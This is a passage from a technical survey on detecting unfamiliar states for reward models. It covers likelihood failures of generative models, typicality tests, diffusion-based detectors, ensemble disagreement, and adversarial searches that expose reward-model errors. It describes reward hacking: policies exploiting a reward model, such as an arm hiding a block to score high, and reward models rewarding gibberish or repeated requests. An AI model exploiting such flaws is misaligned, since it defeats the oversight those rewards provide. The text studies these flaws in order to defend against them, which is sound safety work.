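For a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate with the best bump width shrinks in proportion to

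$$n^{-\frac{4}{4+d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. In one dimension the exponent is −4/5, the rate given in *Minimum Local Distance Density Estimation* (2014). Halving the error then takes 2.4 times as many examples. In ten dimensions it takes 11 times as many. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and there it takes about $10^{925}$ times as many. Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*.

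The formula gives only the rate of improvement, but one can calculate actual sample sizes for a simple case. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the task is to estimate the height of its peak with a typical error below about 32%. With Gaussian bumps of the best width, the numbers are:

| Dimensions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
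| 10 | 842,000 |
| 20 | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ |

The 2,700 images in the robot example would not quite be enough in six dimensions.

These figures apply to a method that assumes nothing about the data except smoothness. Images have much more structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and the same edge or texture can appear anywhere in the frame. Deep generative models can use these regularities to learn from far fewer examples.

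Results on held-out images support this reply. Researchers usually report image likelihoods in *bits per dimension*, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that treated all 256 brightness levels as equally likely would score 8 bits. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Glow scored 3.39 bits on its training images and 3.46 on new images from the same collection. The gap is small, so most of what the model learned carried over to new photographs.

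### House numbers that look more likely than the training images

In the same study, the researchers then tested the model on photographs to which it should have assigned a low likelihood. These were pictures of house numbers taken from the street (SVHN), in the same size and format as CIFAR-10 images. The researchers also trained a model on small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST).

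| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits | 2.389 bits (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 bits | 1.833 bits (MNIST) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images were more likely than the familiar ones. The difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per pixel value. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about $10^{994}$.

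The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images didn't cause this result. Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihoods when it was trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet. The same happened with two other kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, the autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a short vector and reconstructs it. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods.

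A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a term for how much the flow stretches space around the image. The stretching term seemed to explain the higher likelihood of house numbers, since the Gaussian term was slightly lower for them, as it should be. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a flow that stretches space equally for every image, but it also assigned house numbers a higher likelihood.

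The finding undermined the idea behind the density detector for reward models, an idea that dates back at least to Christopher Bishop's 1994 proposal for neural networks in general. The failure could be serious in the robot example. Very plain images tend to get high likelihoods, so if the arm covered the camera lens, the dark image might easily pass the threshold.

### A Gaussian whose most likely point never occurs

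A perfectly known density can behave in the same way. Suppose that 64 by 64 colour images followed a standard Gaussian distribution in 12,288 dimensions, with a plain grey image at the centre. The log density at distance $r$ from the centre is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The squared distance $r^2$ is a sum of 12,288 squared values, each averaging 1, so it averages 12,288. Nearly all samples therefore lie at a radius between 108 and 114, close to $\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 111$. The second term is about −6,144 at that radius and 0 at the centre, so the grey image has a log density about 6,144 higher than a typical sample.

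Under a standard Gaussian in 12,288 dimensions, the image at the mean has the highest density, but a sample will almost never resemble it. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and volume grows extremely fast with radius in so many dimensions. If a thin shell at radius 111 is shrunk to half its size, the density in it rises by a factor of $e^{4608}$, but its volume falls by a factor of $2^{12288}$, or about $e^{8517}$. A sample is therefore about $e^{3909}$ times less likely to land in the smaller shell.

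A detector that accepts every image above some likelihood would accept the grey image before any real sample.

### Typical sets

One proposed remedy is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The *typical set* of a distribution contains the examples whose log-likelihood is close to the average. For the Gaussian, it is the shell near radius 111. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers have high density but lie outside the typical set. They point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

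Their test takes a batch of $M$ images and computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. To choose a threshold, they repeatedly draw batches from held-out training-type images and find the value that 99% of them stay below. The table shows how often the test flagged batches of unfamiliar images with Glow. It flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

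| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

In the Gaussian example, the centre's log density is 78 standard deviations above the average, so a single image would be enough to detect the difference. The likelihoods of real photographs vary far more, because a clear sky is much easier to predict than a crowded street. An unusual likelihood for one image is therefore weak evidence that the image is unfamiliar. Averaging over a batch removes much of this variation.

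Testing images in batches is awkward for a reward detector, which has to evaluate each state separately. An engineer could test consecutive camera frames as a batch, but these are nearly identical, so 25 frames would give much less evidence than 25 independent photographs.

Some unfamiliar images also have ordinary likelihoods. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as new faces, and no batch size could help. When a PixelCNN was trained on clothing, images of letters had such typical likelihoods that the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. The Gaussian shows how this can happen. A point with one coordinate equal to 111 and all the others equal to 0 is at the typical radius, although a standard Gaussian would almost never produce a coordinate that large.

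### Plain images and low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts. If a model $p$ scores images from some distribution $Q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q)$$

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from the model. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so it lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images, as a detector needs. The *entropy* $H(Q)$ measures how varied and unpredictable the images from $Q$ are, and does not depend on the model. If the unfamiliar images are much more predictable than the familiar ones, their low entropy can raise their likelihood by more than the divergence lowers it.

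Suppose the model is a perfect fit to familiar data that follow $N(0,1)$ in each dimension, while unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Per dimension, the figures are:

| | Divergence from the model | Entropy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0 | 1.419 | −1.419 |
| Unfamiliar data | 1.808 | −0.884 | −0.924 |

The unfamiliar data come out 0.495 higher in each dimension. Over 12,288 dimensions, that adds up to an advantage of about 6,080.

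Unfamiliar images can have a higher average log-likelihood without most of them scoring higher than most familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean. Let $\mu$ be the average advantage of unfamiliar images and $\sigma^2$ the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. A random unfamiliar image then scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is about 6,145, so this probability is at least 99.98%. A detector that flags low likelihoods would have an AUROC below 0.0002.

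This also shows a weakness in the typicality test, which uses the entropy of the training images but not that of the images being tested. The test could miss a set of unfamiliar images whose large divergence and low entropy add up to the usual total.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but a later experiment supports them. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy, and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Without noise, the likelihood almost always ranked the house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. With noise of standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC rose close to 1, meaning that the likelihood almost always ranked the house numbers as less familiar. If pixel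 values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is less than three brightness levels out of 256, so the digits would still be easy to read.

### Local detail

Another explanation is that the likelihood mostly measures generic or low-level features. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that flows learn generic features of images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models.

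The CIFAR-10 figures show why this is plausible. At 3.464 bits per dimension, an average test image takes about 10,600 bits to describe, of which only 3.3 are needed to specify which of the ten classes it belongs to. Nearly all the rest describe the exact brightness of each pixel, and a model can predict much of that from neighbouring pixels without identifying what the picture shows. Such predictions work well in large areas of even colour, which images of house numbers tend to have.

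For the robot arm, the position of the block might greatly affect the reward but barely affect the likelihood of the image. A change in the lighting or a blurrier lens could easily affect the likelihood more.

This account fits the entropy explanation. An image whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours comes from a low-entropy source, and a model that has learned how neighbouring pixels usually relate will predict its pixels well even if it was never trained on such an image.

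### Errors in the fitted model

The Gaussian and entropy examples assume a perfect density, but real models also have errors. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trace some of these errors to the shape of the Gaussian that flows and variational autoencoders start from. A Gaussian has a single peak, while images may form separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A flow deforms space continuously, so it can't split one peak cleanly into two. It leaves a bridge of high density between the clusters, where there are no data.

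They demonstrated this in two dimensions, with training data in two clusters and outliers close to the midpoint between them. A flow based on a single Gaussian gave the training data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and the outliers −4.87, which is not much lower. A flow based on a mixture of two Gaussians gave the outliers −40.11.

The change also helped with images. The researchers trained Glow on trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST and assigned each class to its own peak. The average log-likelihood of handwritten digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680, and the digits no longer scored higher than the clothes. But the mismatch can't be the only cause, because digits still had high likelihoods when they trained a single-peaked model on trousers alone. The remedy is also hard to scale. They had to sort the images into clusters before training, and they used small subsets because a full collection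 would need many clusters.

Researchers still dispute how much of the CIFAR-10 result comes from model error. Zhang and colleagues, whose argument Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise, assume that the true distributions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every SVHN image of a house number a density of zero, so any high likelihood must be a mistake. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that even slight noise in the images makes the distributions overlap, since Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other. They are right, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because a density can be positive everywhere and still be extremely small for images of house numbers.

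### Reordering densities by changing the representation

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even to a perfect density model. The density of a state depends on the numbers used to describe it, and engineers could usually have chosen different numbers.

On the rail, the density of annotated states is 2/3 at position 3 and 1/3 at position 4, so position 3 seems twice as familiar. Now suppose the sensor's scale is compressed above 3.5, so that each centimetre of rail takes up a quarter as much of the scale as before. The states there are squeezed into a quarter of the space, so their density is four times as high. Position 4 now has a density of 4/3 and seems twice as familiar as position 3, although the robot, the block and the annotated states have not changed.

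In general, an invertible function $f$ that converts the old description into a new one divides the density at each state by how much $f$ expands the space around it, as in the formula for flows. Because $f$ is invertible, both descriptions contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether a state is an anomaly should therefore not depend on the description, at least with unlimited data and a perfect model. A perfect classifier would give the same answer in both descriptions, but a density threshold can give different answers because the density changes.

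They prove that the freedom to reorder is almost complete. Choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some minimum. If the original density is positive everywhere, there is an invertible change of description under which the density of every state equals its score. It is enough to stretch and compress a single coordinate:

$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

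This function spreads states out where their original density is higher than the desired score and packs them together where it is lower. If the score is constant, every state ends up with the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between them.

Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't make likelihood a good test of familiarity either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For a standard Gaussian, one can imagine a whirlpool that rotates a small region until the two points have changed places. A flow that maps images perfectly onto a Gaussian could therefore put a given image near the centre or far from it.

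They also built an example from pixel colours. Almost all the pixels in their image are nearly black, with colours spread over a cube of side 10 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white, with colours confined to a cube of side 1. The white pixels are a thousand times rarer, but their colours occupy a thousandth of the volume, so their density is about the same. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but a density threshold would flag a few dark grey ones that are barely distinguishable from black.

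The argument doesn't apply where the density is zero, because no change of description can make a zero density positive. A perfect density would therefore flag the reward delusion at position 9 on any scale. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere because deep models spread some density over all possible images. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to models that give probabilities to whole-number pixel values, since renaming the values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Those probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how finely the camera divides up brightness.

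The proofs also don't establish that density detectors usually fail, because they rely on functions built to mislead, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely build such functions in practice. But manufacturers tune camera sensors, and software resizes and compresses images, for reasons unrelated to detecting anomalies. Someone who sets a threshold on pixel densities assumes that the resulting numbers happen to suit anomaly detection.

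### Choosing a representation or a second model

One defence of density models is to choose the representation deliberately. Chang and colleagues did so when they modelled only the position of the robot's hand, and Miao and colleagues did so when they trained InfoRM to keep only what predicts people's preferences. The Mahalanobis distance also helps, because it stays the same when any invertible linear map rescales or mixes the entries of a vector. But Le Lan and Dinh warn that even a compact representation with only relevant information can be stretched non-linearly to give any ranking. Engineers therefore need some reason to expect anomalies to have low density in the representation they choose, which requires some idea of what the anomalies will be like.

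Another option is to compare the model with a second one, fitted to a broader range of images. The score is then a *likelihood ratio*:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{r(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the model of familiar images and $r$ is the background model. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. On the rail, with an even background density of 0.1, position 4 has a ratio of 3.3. Compressing the scale raises the densities to 4/3 and 0.4, but the ratio is still 3.3.

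The entropy cancels too. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the average score over images from $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)$$

The ratio of an image's likelihood under the familiar model to its likelihood under the background model depends only on how much better one model fits the image than the other. A plain image no longer scores higher just for being plain, because both models give it a high likelihood.

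Ren and colleagues trained the background model on randomly altered copies of the familiar images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on millions of unrelated photographs. Serrà and colleagues used the image's file size after ordinary compression such as PNG as theirs, since a general-purpose model predicts images that compress well.

However, someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies will be like. The density model then loses one of its main advantages over a classifier, which is that it needs no comparison data. A bad guess can also give poor results. Kim and Yoon compared several scores using a single type of flow. The table gives the AUROC, with the training images named first in each column.

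| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CelebA vs SVHN | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood with a correction for compressed size | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.183 | 0.087 |

The ratio fixed the best-known failure but did much worse than chance on two other pairs of datasets. The plain likelihood separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, while the ratio reversed the ranking. Typicality did better overall, but it was also weak when the familiar images were faces and the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-10.

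### Recent repairs for flows

Kim and Yoon's method is based on their observation that noise lowers the likelihood of house numbers. The unfamiliar images can't be identified in advance, so the method adds more noise to images that look less familiar by another measure. A network trained on ImageNet converts each image into a vector of features. The method finds the training image with the most similar vector, and the lower the similarity, the more noise it adds. The final score is the flow's likelihood of the noisy image.

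They tested this on ten pairs drawn from six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992. The lowest AUROC was 0.921, for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

However, the density model seems to contribute very little. Using the similarity alone as the score gave an AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and it equalled or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon also discarded the image and gave the flow only random noise, with its strength set by the similarity, and the AUROC was 0.994. In that version, the flow measures only the strength of the noise, which comes entirely from the comparison of features.

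Kim and Yoon don't claim that their method beats similarity alone, but they ran a test to show that the flow can add something. They replaced the real similarities with random values that separated the two groups only moderately (AUROC of about 0.76), and the full method then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the flow in this test was trained on SVHN, and its likelihood alone had already scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs. The test shows that a good likelihood can partly make up for a poor similarity measure, but it doesn't show that the flow helps where likelihoods fail.

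This suggests that an engineer with a few thousand annotated camera images could use a simpler detector that compares features from a pretrained network, without a density model. Like any detector that works on compressed inputs, it would still fail when the features omit the difference that matters.

### Probabilistic circuits

A *probabilistic circuit* builds a distribution over many variables by repeatedly adding and multiplying simpler ones. This structure lets it compute exact probabilities for any subset of the variables, such as one corner of an image. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) reports that, despite this exactness, circuits used as classifiers are also overconfident on unfamiliar data. To remedy this, the paper estimates the uncertainty that randomly dropping parts of the circuit would produce.

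*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) uses the probabilities from inside a probabilistic circuit instead of only the final likelihood. Each example gives a list of probabilities, one for each selected part of the circuit. The test averages these lists over a batch and measures how far the result is from the average that the circuit predicts. Two images with the same likelihood can still have different lists, so this test could catch some cases that a typicality test misses.

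They tested the method on five collections of tabular data and on black-and-white handwritten digits, with one digit as the familiar class and each of the others as unfamiliar. They report detection rates rather than AUROC. With digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and batches of ten, the test detected 99.7% of unfamiliar batches, compared with 90.5% for the overall likelihood and 94.4% for typicality. It falsely flagged 7.8% of familiar batches. For single images, it detected only 41.9%, compared with 62.4% for typicality.

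At the full size of 28 by 28 pixels, the circuit no longer fitted the digits well, and its samples looked broken and noisy. The test then flagged 82.3% of familiar batches of 1,000 images, up from 17.8% at the smaller size. It had correctly detected that real digits differ from the distribution the circuit had learned, but that is useless for finding unfamiliar images. So the estimation problem occurs even with 784 black-and-white pixels, far fewer values than a colour camera image contains.

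In the 2026 workshop paper *Membership Circuits*, Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues use circuits to judge single examples. They compute an exact *p-value*, which is the probability that a sample from the circuit's distribution would be at least as unusual as the example. The p-value is exact only for the fitted circuit, so its reliability on real data depends on how well the circuit fits that data.

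### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have overtaken flows as image generators, but their likelihoods are no better at detecting unfamiliar images. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports that the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 separated new CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance. The average AUROC over 12 pairs of image collections was 0.584.

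Many recent detectors therefore measure how well the model removes added noise, as Kumar and colleagues did for the robot hand. They score an image by its *reconstruction error*, the distance between the restored image and the original. A model trained on faces should be better at restoring faces than house numbers. But plain images are easy to restore even when they are unfamiliar, so this score can mislead in much the same way as the likelihood.

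Javid and colleagues give an example in which even an ideal model restores unfamiliar data better than familiar data. In one dimension, suppose all familiar states are near −1 or 1, and an unfamiliar state is at 0. After heavy noise is added, the model can't determine which cluster a state came from, so its best estimate is close to 0. This is nearly right for the unfamiliar state but wrong by about 1 for every familiar one.

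The midpoint is distinctive because two answers fit the noisy input about equally well, so a small change to that input can move the model's guess towards either one. DUO measures this kind of sensitivity as well as the reconstruction error. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how much the features inside the network change. It then standardises the two scores using familiar images and takes their weighted sum. The researchers chose the weights and the layer to measure without using any unfamiliar images.

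The table compares the AUROC of the diffusion model's likelihood, DUO and EigenScore. EigenScore, the best earlier method in the study, estimates how uncertain the model is about the clean image.

| Training images vs unfamiliar images | Likelihood | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.545 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
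| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.584 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO also did well on larger images, with an average AUROC of 0.999 when faces of 256 by 256 pixels were the familiar class and animals and microscope images were the unfamiliar ones. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. At that speed, checking all 50 million steps of an Atari agent one at a time would still take DUO more than five months.

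The original CIFAR-10 and SVHN failure is therefore largely solved, although the scores that succeed are no longer likelihoods. The remaining failures are harder to predict. DUO is barely better than chance at telling faces from the varied photographs of CIFAR-100, while DiffPath, another diffusion method, scores 0.887 on that pair. When the familiar images are house numbers and the unfamiliar ones are faces, DiffPath scores only 0.328 and DUO scores 0.996. An engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar images will look like can't tell from these results which method to use.

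The rows that pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 are probably the most relevant to a robot. Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. A camera image with the block hidden behind the arm would resemble the annotated images even more closely than the two datasets resemble each other.

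## Whether an unfamiliar state is one where the reward is wrong

A density model and a binary classifier both measure how closely a state resembles the annotated ones. Engineers need to know something else, which is whether the predicted reward is right. The robot arm shows how the two can come apart:

| | Predicted reward is right | Predicted reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | The gripper holds the block in the air, as in hundreds of annotated images. | The gripper hovers between the camera and the block. Annotators mistook this view for a successful lift, and the reward model repeats their mistake. |
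| **Unfamiliar state** | The gripper lifts the block above a new blue tablecloth, and the reward model still scores the lift correctly. | The arm hides the block from the camera, and the reward model predicts a high reward. |

A perfect test of familiarity would accept the false lift and reject the real one above the blue cloth. Suppose a policy visits 1,000 states, and the reward is right in 700 of the 750 familiar states and 200 of the 250 unfamiliar ones. The perfect test flags all 250 unfamiliar states, although the reward is wrong in only 50 of them, and misses the 50 errors in familiar states. A better density model or classifier can't improve on this, because these numbers depend on the labels and on how well the reward model generalises.

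### Errors on the annotated states

Xu and Denil treat the annotated states as ones where the reward model is reliable, because its training error on them is low. But a large network can memorise its labels, so low training error is weak evidence that the model will be accurate on new states, even ones very similar to the annotated states.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference for language models. The researchers trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on people's choices between summaries, and did the same for replies from an assistant. On new comparisons from the same datasets, the models agreed with the annotators only 66% to 71% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was probably low partly because people often disagree about which of two replies is better. On a task with clearer labels, judging whether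 one text supports another, accuracy was 87% to 91%.

Engineers could choose the reliable examples more carefully by using cross-validation. They would split the annotated states into ten parts, train a reward model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until every state has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A detector trained only on the states with small errors would learn where the reward model generalises, not just where labels exist.

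This works only if the labels are right, though random mistakes do limited damage. If annotators mislabel one image in ten at random, a network trained with squared error learns to predict about 0.9 for a lift and 0.1 for a failure, which still ranks them correctly. But if they label every image of the gripper in front of the block as a lift, the network learns to predict 1 for all of them. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so the held-out error is low too. The images also have high density, and a classifier accepts them. To find the mistake, engineers need information that the annotators didn't have, such as a second camera or a force sensor in the gripper.

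### Disagreement between reward models

A familiarity detector gives the same verdict whichever reward model it guards, even if one reward model copes with the blue tablecloth and another doesn't. This is the main argument for examining the reward model itself. The usual way to do so is to train an ensemble of reward models from different starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, define the disagreement about a response $y$ to a request $x$ as a standard deviation:

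$$U(x,y) = \mathrm{std}\big(R_1(x,y), \dots, R_K(x,y)\big)$$

Engineers first rescale each reward model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the labels makes the models give similar predictions for annotated examples. Elsewhere, the predictions depend partly on chance, so they tend to spread out. If all the models still agree about a lift above a blue cloth, the engineers have some reason to trust the reward.

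On the rail, suppose the true reward rises from 0 at position 2 to 1 at the block. Three reward models all predict about 0.67 at position 4, but at position 9 they predict 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8. The standard deviation of 0.5 is a clear warning, but subtracting it from the average still leaves 1.8, far more than the reward of 1 at the block. The penalty would have to exceed 2.6 standard deviations for the policy to score higher at the block than at position 9. Even the lowest prediction is too high, as Xu and Denil found with their ensemble on the walking task.

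Reward models trained on comparisons need an extra step because their loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for the same request doesn't change the loss. Two ensemble members can therefore rank all responses identically and still give very different scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions. For the better response in each pair, the median variance of their scores ranged from 3.81 on chat requests to 5.14 on safety requests. Some of this variance comes from arbitrary constants, but the members also disagreed about the difference in reward between the two responses. They disagreed much less on reasoning questions. Eisenstein and colleagues limit the arbitrary constants by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's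 rewards towards zero.

### Why the members can share an error

The members of an ensemble often start as copies of the same pretrained network. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one language model several times and gave each copy its own randomly initialized final layer. They also randomly weighted each comparison by 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each learned from about half the data. Their results with ensembles were negative, and they suspected that the shared starting point was the cause.

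Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds and making five reward models from each pretrained model. They used one reward model to choose the best of several responses. Other reward models with the same pretraining also overrated the chosen responses, while those with different pretraining scored them much lower.

More varied ensembles also worked better. Summaries chosen by an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so these figures may not reflect errors that it shared with the other reward models.

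Even in the varied ensembles, members shared some errors. After policy training, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the annotated data. Summaries became twice as long. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every member apparently extended this preference to lengths far beyond those in the annotated data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

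Adding more data of the same kind can make this worse. Suppose every reward model on the rail has to be a straight line. With a few noisy labels between 2 and 5, the models' slopes differ, so they disagree at 9. With a million labels, they all learn nearly the same slope and predict about 2.3 at 9, so the disagreement disappears even though the reward delusion remains.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how much uncertainty the data left about the layer's weights. As they added training images, this uncertainty shrank and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, until it was close to a single classifier's.

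### Searching for responses that split the reward models

Disagreement can also help engineers find errors before a policy exploits them. Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to write responses that one reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and another, $R_2$, scores very low. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

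The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the same request. The constant $C$ makes any response below this threshold count as worse than any above it. With $\lambda$ set between 8 and 12, a low score from $R_2$ matters much more than an extra-high score from $R_1$. Without this weighting, the search could settle on good responses that both reward models score highly, but to different degrees.

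The search found serious errors in three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the 27-billion-parameter model had ranked a worse response above a better one in 100% of the sampled cases, the 70-billion-parameter model in 83%, and the 340-billion-parameter model in 79%. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the request, another to responses with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to responses without punctuation.

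Engineers can then use these responses as training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for up to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

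They also measured how well disagreement predicts quality, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary responses but −0.70 for adversarial ones. The scores from $R_1$ were similar in both groups, so $R_1$ had overrated the poor adversarial responses. But the search had selected responses with low scores from $R_2$, so the strong correlation may largely mean that those low scores were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the search does not select for responses that both reward models overrate.

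Because the correlation is near zero, subtracting disagreement from the reward for ordinary responses mostly adds noise. Penalizing disagreement only above a high threshold would avoid this.

### Uncertainty that depends only on the inputs

Some measures of a reward model's uncertainty are really measures of familiarity. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate this uncertainty for language models, including two kinds of ensemble. Another of the four fits a single linear layer to a vector of features $z$ that a language model computes from the request and response. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty is

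$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

The sum runs over the annotated comparisons, where $z^+$ belongs to the preferred response and $z^-$ to the rejected one. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose the two features are length and the use of lists, and the responses in each of 1,000 comparisons differ by 1 in length but not in their use of lists. With $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty is about 0.03 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1 for a response with features (0, 1). The method flags the use of lists as uncertain because the annotators never compared responses that differed in this way.

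Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ leaves $H$ unchanged, so the uncertainty doesn't depend on which responses people preferred. Like the Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM, it measures how unusual a response is in a space of features.

This method scored highest in most of the settings in *RewardUQ*, although an ensemble beat it with one of the three training datasets. The score rises with confident correct rankings and falls with confident wrong ones. A ranking counts as confident if the ranges of plausible rewards for the two responses don't overlap. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model greatly helped the methods that keep the language model's features fixed. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

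The variance of an ensemble's predictions is also closely linked to how familiar an input is. *Random network distillation* trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, frozen network with random weights on a set of examples. The trained network's error tends to be small near those examples and large elsewhere. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks of matching architecture, the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions at every input.

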